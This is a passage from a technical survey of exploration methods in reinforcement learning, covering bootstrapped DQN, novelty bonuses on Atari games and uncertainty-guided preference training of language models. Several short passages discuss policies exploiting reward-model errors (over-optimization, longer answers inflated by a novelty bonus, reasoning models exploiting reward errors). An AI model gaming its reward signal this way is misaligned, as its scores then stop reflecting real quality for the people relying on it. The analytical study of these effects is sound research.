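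Bootstrapped DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the total future reward that follows each possible action. It gives the network several output heads, ten in the game experiments, picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Keeping the same head for the whole episode is essential. If half the heads predict more reward for going right at every step and half for going left, a learner that keeps one head reaches the far end, $N$ steps to the right, in half of its episodes, while one that picks a new head at every step does so with probability $2^{-N}$.

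A randomly initialized head is exponentially unlikely to favor going right everywhere, but the method needs only one head that overestimates the value of going right at the furthest point reached so far. Each head learns the value of a position from its own prediction for the next one, so training gradually passes the overestimate back to the start of the corridor. That head then leads the learner back to the furthest point it has reached.

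The researchers tested this on chains of increasing length, with a small reward at the near end as a distraction and a few spare steps per episode. They allowed 2,000 episodes and counted a chain as solved once the learner had completed 100 perfect ones. For a chain of length $N$, they give a conservative lower bound of $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes for any learner without deep exploration, which exceeds the limit from $N = 22$ onward. Only bootstrapped DQN solved long chains. Methods that picked a new head at every step or followed a majority vote of the heads failed, although they used the same network design.

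In a harder version, a move to the right succeeded only half the time. Bootstrapped DQN had about as little regret as exact posterior sampling with a complete table of the positions. It did far better than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a proven near-optimal regret bound. That bound held, but it was too loose to matter at this scale.

In these experiments, the heads' random starting weights made them differ enough to explore, even when all heads trained on exactly the same data. Osband and colleagues warned that this would not always work, and later tests confirmed it. The 2023 experiments used the Behaviour Suite, which included DeepSea, a grid version of the chain. On DeepSea, a plain ensemble and dropout both did about as badly as a single network. Only the epinet and ensembles with prior functions consistently solved the large grids.

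Results on Atari games were more mixed. Across 49 games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were roughly similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player climbs through rooms full of traps to collect keys and open doors, bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames. It failed to learn from the discovery and finished with a best score of 100, compared with 4,753 for an average human.

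### Random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added their novelty bonus to the game's own reward and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-training algorithm. Training took 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. They also tested a bonus based on the error in predicting the next screen. The average final scores on six hard games were:

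| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Next-screen error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

This method was the first to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Learners that pursued only the bonus, with no game reward, still found more than half of the rooms. The bonus encouraged them to collect keys and avoid traps because reaching new rooms requires both.

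The next-screen bonus fails because it rewards uncertainty that comes from chance, like the uncertainty in the coin prompt. The researchers made the game randomly repeat the player's previous move, so a learner near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The learner moved back and forth between two rooms, collecting a bonus for an error that more data could not remove. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target is fixed.

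Once the learner had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such moments were rare in its past experience. It also rarely finished the level, which has six doors but only four keys. The last room is behind two of the doors, so the player must pass up easy rewards early on to save keys. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

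### The same bonuses in sixty games

Burda and colleagues changed several things besides the bonus, including how the learner combined the two kinds of reward and how long it trained. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of the bonus by adding four different bonuses to the same learner, a strong descendant of DQN called Rainbow, and training each version for 200 million frames. Two bonuses estimated how often the learner had seen similar screens, one was random network distillation, and one measured the error in predicting the consequences of the learner's actions. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability.

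On *Montezuma's Revenge*, three of the bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline. Random network distillation did no better than the older count-based methods. On the six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and ε-greedy clearly beat them on *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by about as much on others. The only method that improved on ε-greedy overall uses no bonus and instead adds learned noise to the network's weights.

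The researchers checked two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. Bonuses are usually tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might favor too much exploration, so they retuned two of them on five other games, but the overall result did not change. They also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games, and none of the methods benefited. They argue that these games were labeled "hard" because an early DQN failed on them, and that stronger learners no longer needed help. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges that it tested the distillation bonus without the accompanying techniques that had been critical to its original score, so the comparison is a fair test of the bonus but not of the full method.

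All four bonuses measure novelty or prediction error, but a bonus based on uncertainty about future reward might do better. In *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) use the standard deviation of bootstrapped DQN's heads as an optimistic bonus, and prove that this is equivalent to the elliptical bonus in linear problems. They report that their method beat several strong exploration methods across 49 Atari games. The method also updates each episode from the last step to the first, so that uncertainty about later steps reaches earlier ones, and they attribute much of the gain in efficiency to this change.

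### Too much exploration

A learner can also lose reward by exploring more than the problem justifies. In one bandit problem from Riquelme and colleagues, the actions were investment portfolios whose returns were linear in the inputs by construction, and there were only 3,713 rounds. Thompson sampling with a Bayesian linear model had 5.7% of the regret of random choice, while a greedy linear model had 2.2%. Thompson sampling does not account for how many rounds remain, so it gave up reward for information that it had little time to use.

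Approximations can make this much worse. One example is a diagonal approximation of the covariance matrix $S^{-1}$. Suppose that a learner has observed the feature vector $(1,1)$ nine times, with $\lambda = 1$. Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \frac{1}{19}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & -9 \\ -9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The exact squared width for $(1,1)$ is $2/19 \approx 0.11$. Keeping only the diagonal of $S^{-1}$ gives $20/19 \approx 1.05$, so a familiar action looks ten times as uncertain as it is. If 30 features always move together this way, the error is a factor of about 260. On Covertype, this approximation raised the regret of a linear Thompson sampler from 34% to 95% of the regret of random choice. Dropping the off-diagonal entries of $S$ before inverting it, as variational inference does, left the regret at 34%.

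With neural networks, exploration itself can cause the excess, even if the posterior is accurate. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) considers learners that use optimism or posterior sampling to choose a plausible model of how their environment responds, then plan with it. Because neural networks have such a large eluder dimension, the chosen model may change completely from one round to the next, and the policy changes with it.

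Zhang's remedy first finds the best policy for the single model that fits the data best. It then adjusts that policy to do well on average over many plausible models, without moving far from it. The expected regret is provably at most three times any bound that holds for posterior sampling, so a learner can give up random draws of whole models without losing much in the worst case. Zhang reports that experiments confirmed both the over-exploration and the benefit of the remedy. The theorem is of little use for neural networks, because the bounds for posterior sampling are already useless there.

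### What carries over to language models

The learners in these experiments started from random weights, whereas a language model starts from a policy that already prefers sensible responses. A learner with no preferences takes the right step in the chain with probability 0.5 and needs about $10^{15}$ episodes on average to complete 50 steps. If pretraining raises that probability to 0.9, the average falls to about 190 episodes, but if pretraining lowers it to 0.1, the average rises to $10^{50}$. A strong prior can therefore replace deep exploration on familiar kinds of problems and make unfamiliar ones harder.

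Most fine-tuning uses single-turn tasks, which have no sequence of situations to plan through, so the bandit results are more relevant to it than the game results. The chain results become relevant when a model works through many steps with tools and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. The result on commitment would then apply directly, because a model that drew a new hypothesis at every step would lose the benefit of Thompson sampling.

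The largest difference between these problems and text generation is the number of actions. The bandits made from datasets had at most 14 actions, and an Atari controller allows 18, so a learner can compute the value and uncertainty of each one before choosing. With text, it can do this only for the responses it has sampled. Novelty is also a better guide in games than in text, because a new room in *Montezuma's Revenge* usually means progress.

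In their comparison, Ali Taïga and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms, and that exploration bonuses had almost no advantage outside the game on which researchers had developed them. Researchers therefore need to test an exploration bonus for language models on more than one kind of task, against an equally well-tuned baseline with the same starting model and amount of training.

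## Experiments with preference feedback on language models

In fine-tuning from preferences, each label takes a rater's time, so researchers usually judge an exploration method by how many labels it saves. A learner can use an uncertainty estimate to choose which responses a rater compares, or it can add a bonus to the policy's training. The largest reported savings come from choosing which responses to compare.

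### Which two responses to compare

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* using Gemini Nano, which they kept frozen. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, chose between them. An epistemic neural network, made of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's features, learned from these choices to score responses. To measure progress, the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, then had the simulated rater compare each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

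The best selection rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one of the ten networks at random and takes that network's highest-scoring response, then repeats this until it gets a different second response. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule that used a single reward model without uncertainty. The single model and the ensemble predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble made much better joint predictions, as in the Neural Testbed.

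A rule called infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. It picks the pair for which the predicted choice varies most across the ensemble. Suppose two networks score four responses as follows:

| Response | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 0 |

Infomax compares C with D because one network gives C a 95% chance of winning and the other gives it 5%, even though both networks rate C and D below A and B. Double Thompson sampling instead compares A with B, which helps identify the best response.

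These savings depend on the shape of the learning curves. All the win rates leveled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the small networks. When a baseline's curve is nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving in 2022 found that choosing comparisons by the uncertainty of bootstrap ensembles of language reward models did no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. They attributed this partly to the ensemble members all starting from the same model. The ten networks of Dwaracherla and colleagues also shared a language model, so sharing one does not always ruin the uncertainty estimate. However, their training penalized each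 network for moving away from its own random starting weights, which preserves disagreement that a plain bootstrap can lose.

### Online training with a hundred reward heads

Asghari and colleagues extended this approach to a policy that changes during training. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained to follow instructions. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, simulated the rater. It scored two responses, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores to the probability of preferring one over the other, and sampled a choice according to that probability.

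The learner's own reward model has a main head, which supplies the rewards for training the policy, and an ensemble that measures uncertainty. The ensemble consists of 100 fixed random networks, each paired with a trained one, as in randomized prior functions. All the heads take the same features as input from a copy of the language model, and together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

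Training proceeds in batches of 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that the first response wins. The learner sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
3. The 64 choices update the main head and the shared features, then the 100 trained networks, with the features held fixed during this last step.
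4. The learner updates the policy with rewards from the main head, using the pair it sent to the rater and the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It then takes further policy steps on new prompts that need no labels.

Like the mutual information, the variance in step 2 is zero when every member has learned that raters are evenly split, so the learner doesn't request labels for such pairs. In one example with an untrained ensemble, the task was to identify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and highest for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

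For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

where $P$ comes from the main head and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. A further term keeps the policy near a moving average of its own past weights. Without the nudge, the win rate of online training eventually collapsed. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but gave worse results than the nudge.

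The nudge helps, possibly because it stops the policy from lowering the probability of everything it writes and drifting toward text that nobody has rated. The learner uses every pair in both orders. If the first response has a predicted 80% chance of winning, the multipliers without the nudge are +0.3 for it and −0.3 for the other response. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, they are +0.35 and −0.25. The first response still gains on the second, but the update pushes the first up more strongly than it pushes the second down.

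The full method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Offline training here means collecting all the comparisons from the starting model, fitting a reward model once and then training the policy.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The tenfold saving combines several changes, since the full method differs from offline training in more than its use of uncertainty. Two intermediate algorithms help to separate them:

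| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Nudge | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | No | Two random responses |
| Periodic | New policy after every 25,600 choices | No | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy, updated after every 64 choices | Yes | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Full method | Current policy, updated after every 64 choices | Yes | Highest-variance pair out of 16 |

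The plain online algorithm already has frequent updates and the nudge, so the gap between its curve and the full method's measures the effect of the uncertainty estimate. The full method's main head is also a small network instead of a linear layer, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change did not improve the other algorithms. On their curves, plain online training does much better than offline training and the full method does better still, so the uncertainty estimate accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The paper shows the win rates only as curves and does not state how many labels the full method saves compared with plain online training.

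We can learn little about the result at 20,000 choices from the periodic algorithm, because it collects the same data as offline training until it replaces its first policy after 25,600 choices.

Even the gap between the two online algorithms may have more than one cause. Both train the policy on the pairs they send to the rater. A pair on which the heads disagree usually differs in content, so training on it may improve the policy more even if its label is no more informative. A further control could select pairs by how much they differ in meaning, without using an uncertainty estimate.

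The paper also projects that the full method with one million choices would match offline training on one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This comes from fitting each algorithm's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Between the measured result and the projection, the full method's labels grow 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, while the equivalent number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold. The fitted exponent $b$ must therefore be about $\log 5000/\log 50 \approx 2.2$ times as large for the full method as for offline training. The projection assumes that this ratio holds up to a billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%, although the curves in the 2024 experiment leveled off.

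A tenfold reduction in labels can also correspond to a modest difference in quality. For example, if $b$ were 0.05 for offline training, ten times as many labels would raise its win rate from 70% to only about 73%.

The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, points out that the study relies on a single simulator and collected no new human labels. The same simulator supplied the training choices and judged the final policies. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner assumes but real raters may not follow. The study is hard to replicate because the prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues write that they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

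The uncertainty estimate covers only the heads. The shared features change during training, but all 100 members use the same ones, so they still cannot disagree about a difference that the features miss. The result from Asghari and colleagues shows that an estimate with this limitation can still be useful for choosing comparisons. They list uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

### An elliptical bonus for preference training

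Other methods put the uncertainty into the policy's own training, as XPO, VPO and the General Exploratory Bonus do without an explicit estimate. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces DEPO, which uses the elliptical formula. It averages a frozen language model's last-layer features over each response and reduces them to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection. For each comparison $i$, it takes the difference $v_i$ between the two responses' features and adds $v_iv_i^\top$ to the matrix $S$. The policy then maximizes

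$$-L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_i \sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i,y'_i) + b_i\big), \qquad b_i = \gamma\sqrt{v_i^\top S^{-1}v_i},$$

where $y'_i$ is one of the two responses in the comparison and $\hat r_\pi$ is the policy's implicit reward.

The theory prescribes a value for $\gamma$, but in practice DEPO sets $\gamma$ to a constant divided by the median width of past comparisons. In the main experiments the constant is 0.02, so a typical bonus is always about 0.02. The bonus is still larger for unfamiliar comparisons than for familiar ones, but it doesn't shrink as data accumulate, unlike the bonus in the linear theory.

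The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. In a separate test on programming problems, they marked the program that passed more test cases as preferred. The table shows results after the third round, in percent. AlpacaEval 2 is a public test of instruction following, and the in-domain prompts resemble the training prompts. POPO is the earlier method that avoids an exponential dependence on the reward range.

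| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | In-domain win rate | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The stated error margins for the first two columns are between 0.5 and 0.7 points, so DEPO's lead over POPO there is small. DEPO's in-domain lead over DPO grew from 0.2 points after the first round to 1.6 after the third, as we would expect if exploration improves the data for later rounds. The comparisons DEPO collected also covered the feature space somewhat more evenly.

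But the elliptical term can hardly explain these gains if the training followed the formula above. The features come from a frozen model, so $b_i$ is a fixed number that the policy cannot change. It affects training only by shifting the point at which the slope of $\sigma$ is evaluated, and a shift of $b$ changes that slope by a factor between $e^{-b}$ and $e^{b}$. For a typical bonus of 0.02, the gradient of that comparison's exploration term therefore changes by at most 2%. For a comparison with five times the median width, the change would be at most about 11%. Tests of different values of $\alpha$ do not isolate the effect of the elliptical term, because $\alpha$ scales the whole added term, most of which would remain with $b_i = 0$.

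### A bonus that counts responses

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same linear theory but replaces the elliptical width with an estimated count. Its method, COPO, adds to the DPO objective the average of $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$ over the policy's responses, where $N$ estimates how often similar responses have appeared.

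COPO obtains this estimate from simulated coin flips. Each time a response appears, the algorithm gives it a new random label of +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the label from the language model's features. For a response that has appeared once, the network can match the label exactly, so its squared output is 1. After four appearances, the best prediction is the average of four flips, whose square is 1/4 on average. After $N$ appearances, the expected square is $1/N$. COPO uses 20 labels at once to reduce the noise. Because the network works on features, seeing one response also raises the estimated count of similar responses.

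The researchers trained two models for three rounds on the UltraFeedback prompts, with a small reward model ranking the responses. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, adjusted for response length:

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama 3, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 30.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| SELM | 20.5 | 21.8 | 24.3 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
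| COPO | 26.4 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |

COPO has the highest score in every column, but better data cannot be the main reason. In the first round, the starting model writes the new responses before the bonus has any effect, so COPO and DPO train on the same kind of data. Yet COPO's lead over DPO is largest after that round, at 5.9 points for Zephyr and 2.8 for Llama 3, and falls to 4.7 and 2.4 by the third. The bonus seems to help mainly by changing how the policy learns from the data it has. SELM's lead over DPO, by contrast, is close to zero after the first round and grows only later.

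The count measures novelty, not uncertainty about the reward, and a model can produce novel responses by writing longer ones. Zephyr's average response grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters in the last round while its length-adjusted win rate fell slightly, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged longer answers. On Llama 3, COPO's final win rate without the length adjustment was 32.9%, below SELM's 34.8%. Reducing the bonus's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the adjusted win rate for Llama 3 from 35.5% to 33.8%.

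### Seeking uncertain responses and avoiding them

A bonus for uncertainty conflicts with a common safeguard in fine-tuning, which is to penalize uncertainty. A reward model makes errors, and a policy trained on its scores tends to find responses that the model scores too highly. Suppose 100 responses all have a true reward of 0, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, and all of that is error. Researchers call the result over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. The errors tend to be largest where the reward model has little data, so the safeguard lowers the rewards of uncertain responses.

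Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both approaches from nearly the same formula. If the plausible rewards of a response follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the policy should train on

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \quad\text{or}\quad \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The plus sign comes from averaging the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ over the plausible rewards. Because the exponential grows so fast, the high values dominate that average. The minus sign comes from imagining an adversary who picks the distribution of the reward but pays a cost for moving it away from the learner's beliefs.

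The sign can change which response is more likely under the policy. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, response B has a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimistic rewards are 1.05 for A and 2.05 for B, and the pessimistic ones are 0.95 and −0.45. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, optimism makes B about 22,000 times as likely as A, while pessimism makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B. Training on the means makes A about seven times as likely as B.

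The size of the uncertainty matters as much as its sign. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance estimated from an ensemble of five reward models has a typical relative error of about 71%, even if the members are independent draws from the right distribution. In the example, such an error would shift B's reward by about 0.9 in either direction, which is more than B's mean reward. The paper contains no experiments on language models.

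The uncertainty term should be a bonus if more labels will follow and a penalty if they won't. If a rater will soon judge response B, trying it does little harm and may reveal that it is better. But if the reward model is final and the policy goes straight to users, nobody will correct the mistake of favoring B when it is worse. COPO and DEPO keep the bonus even in the update that produces their final policy.

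### A pessimistic method

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the confidence ellipsoid from the linear theory in reverse. Their method, AdvPO, assumes that the true reward is nearly linear in the reward model's last-layer features. Among all the weight vectors in the ellipsoid, it finds the one that is worst for the current policy, and it trains the policy to do well even under those weights. It measures reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. If $g$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the worst-case advantage is

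$$\hat\theta^\top g - c\sqrt{g^\top S^{-1}g}.$$

This is the optimistic rule for linear models with the sign of the bonus reversed, applied to an average over responses.

Averaging the features before computing the penalty makes AdvPO less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose the policy produces two responses equally often, and their features relative to the reference average are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. With $S = I$ and $c = 1$, a separate penalty for each response would be 1. But an error in the first weight raises one response's estimated reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it cancels in the policy's average reward, and AdvPO's penalty is zero.

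The matrix $S$ in AdvPO sums over individual responses instead of the differences between compared responses, which can make the method overconfident. If both responses in every comparison were equally long, $S$ would indicate that the data covered length well, although no comparison had shown whether raters prefer longer answers.

In a test where a larger reward model stood in for human judgment, ordinary PPO training raised the score from the learner's own reward model, but the larger model's score eventually fell. AdvPO avoided this decline. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare their responses. On a dialogue dataset, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with PPO, lost 20% and tied the rest. On a summarization dataset, it won 75% and lost 18%. Much of its advantage on summarization came from using reference responses, because it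 won 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that also used them.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reasoning models exploit reward errors more once online training begins. Keeping a policy near its reference prevents some of these errors from affecting it, but does not supply the data needed to correct them.

### Using uncertainty only to choose comparisons

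The method of Asghari and colleagues largely avoids the conflict because it never rewards the policy for uncertainty. The policy trains on the main head's estimate, and the ensemble's disagreement only determines which pair goes to the rater. In the example with responses A and B, the policy trains on the means and generates A about 88% of the time and B about 12%. If these were the only two responses, both would appear among 16 samples about 87% of the time. Since their relative quality is uncertain, the learner would send them to the rater for comparison. If B is better, its estimated reward rises and the policy generates it more often. If B is worse, the learner has used some labels but has not trained the policy to prefer a bad response.

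A system could therefore select comparisons with high uncertainty while penalizing uncertainty in the policy's rewards. Asghari and colleagues rely on new labels to correct the reward model as the policy changes, and do not add such a penalty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work use their uncertainty estimate to select data.

This separation does not protect against errors that all the heads share. If every head overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, their predictions agree, so the learner does not prioritize those answers for feedback while the policy learns to produce them.

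Choosing among existing responses also limits exploration, because the rater can only see responses that the policy has written. A response that the policy writes once in a hundred attempts has about a 15% chance of appearing among 16 samples, but one that it writes once in a million attempts has only a 0.0016% chance. Adding a bonus to the training loss can in principle make rare responses more common, but it also exposes the policy to the reward model's errors.

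Taking candidate responses from other models is a partial solution. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight models and used an ensemble of reward heads only to choose which two responses a large language model judge should compare. The resulting datasets matched or outperformed those built with fixed selection rules, with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

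The best selection rules in that study differed from those in the earlier experiments. Double Thompson sampling picks two responses that might each be the best, but Melikidze and colleagues got better results by pairing a response that might be the best with one that might be the worst. They wanted a dataset for training other models, and a large difference in quality gives a clearer training signal than a small one. Part of that benefit does not require uncertainty estimates. One of the fixed rules pairs responses from a large and a small model of the same family and treats the large model's response as the better one. This rule needs no labels and worked well for DPO, but not for training reward models.

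## Experiments with automatically checked answers

When a program checks the answers, labels are easy to get, and the hard part is finding responses that pass. Most checks also give the same result every time for the same answer, so the only uncertainty left is about responses the model has not tried. A bonus for uncertainty and a bonus for variety therefore have similar effects, because both favor responses unlike the ones the model usually writes, and most of the experiments below cannot separate the two.

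### Counting final answers

Ordinary training makes a model's answers less varied, even on problems it has not solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted how many training problems a model solved at least once during GRPO training, and how many the untrained model solved with the same number of responses. GRPO was ahead at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more problems. Problems on which every response fails have no direct effect on GRPO's updates, yet the model gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems during training than it had before. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones.

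Mathematics problems allow a simple remedy. Even over many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, so a learner can count answers as if each were a lever on a slot machine. Song and colleagues add to each response's score a multiple of

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\Big\},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to problem $x$. The update skips the tokens of the final answer itself, so that the model can't collect the bonus by attaching a new answer to old reasoning.

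This bonus helped models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve their results on new ones. The $1/\sqrt N$ rule comes from problems with noisy rewards, where repeated tries improve the estimate. With a deterministic check, repeating a failed answer gives no new information, but its bonus is still 0.5 after four tries and 0.1 after a hundred. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers hurts generalization. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better and improved on GRPO's test results for both models in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three uses, zero for the fourth and negative from the fifth.

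Another version ignores history and penalizes a response for every other response in the same batch that gives the same answer. On unsolved problems, it produced 5.4 different answers per batch of eight, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the historical count with a constant. It solved fewer training problems than the historical count but ended training with a better pass@k for large $k$. In principle, a model trained with historical counts could fill a whole batch with one rarely used answer, while one trained with the batch penalty could repeat the same eight wrong answers in every epoch.

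Song and colleagues also analyze a bandit with $K$ reasoning paths that lead to only $m$ answers. They first prove that even when $m$ is small, regret can grow with $K/s$, where $s$ is the number of paths that lead to the right answer. This ratio is about the number of random tries needed to hit one of those paths. Regret of order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, with no dependence on $K$, requires the strong assumption that after seeing one path to an answer, the learner can recognize every other path to it. With 50 possible answers, such a learner would find the right one in at most 50 tries. A language model would have to know, before it starts to reason, which lines of reasoning end in an answer already marked wrong. They call the assumption idealized and also study a weaker one, where each observation rules out only a fraction of the paths.

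### An elliptical bonus within each group

Counting final answers doesn't work for programs or proofs, where almost every response is different. RepExp, the method of Tuyls and colleagues, replaces the count with the elliptical bonus. It averages the language model's last-layer hidden states over all tokens of a response and reduces the result to 512 numbers with a random projection. Using features from only the last or next-to-last token required more than twice as many samples as averaging.

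Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. A model writes a large pool of responses to a problem, and RepExp chooses which ones to check. It starts with a random response, then repeatedly adds the one whose features are least covered by those already chosen. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking more than 50% more efficient than random choice on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because the model still writes the whole pool. It therefore suits tasks where checks are expensive, such as protein design. In a simulated version of that task, RepExp needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240 for random choice.

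With the weakest models, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, RepExp did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse, which is consistent with the idea that the bonus depends on the quality of the features. RepExp also failed on pools sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that such responses are often incoherent and therefore look novel without being correct. RepExp can't learn to avoid them because it never uses the rewards, whereas a method with a bonus based on uncertainty about the reward should have.

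During training, RepExp adds the squared width $h^\top S^{-1}h$ to the reward, but $S$ covers only the responses to one prompt in the current batch. Suppose seven of eight responses have the features $(1,0)$ and the other has $(0,1)$, with $\lambda = 1$. Then $S$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, so the common responses get a bonus of 0.125 and the rare one gets 0.5. If the same mix appears in the next epoch, the bonuses are the same. In the linear theory, $S$ would keep accumulating responses, so after ten such groups its diagonal entries would be 71 and 11, and the rare response's bonus would fall to 0.09.

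RepExp therefore rewards variety within a group, and a type of response that has failed a thousand times gets the same bonus as one the model has never tried. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which reuses the bonus, describes it as novelty relative to the other responses in the batch. RepExp also draws a new random projection at every training step, so features from different steps would not be comparable even if it kept the matrix. DEPO, from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stays closer to the theory because it keeps both the projection and the matrix throughout training.

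Keeping the matrix would not be enough by itself, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo any shrinkage of the bonuses in groups where every response fails. If all eight responses in the example fail, their rewards differ only by the bonuses. After the division, the odd response scores +2.65 and the others −0.38, however small the bonuses were. The answer-counting bonus avoids this because it is added after the division.

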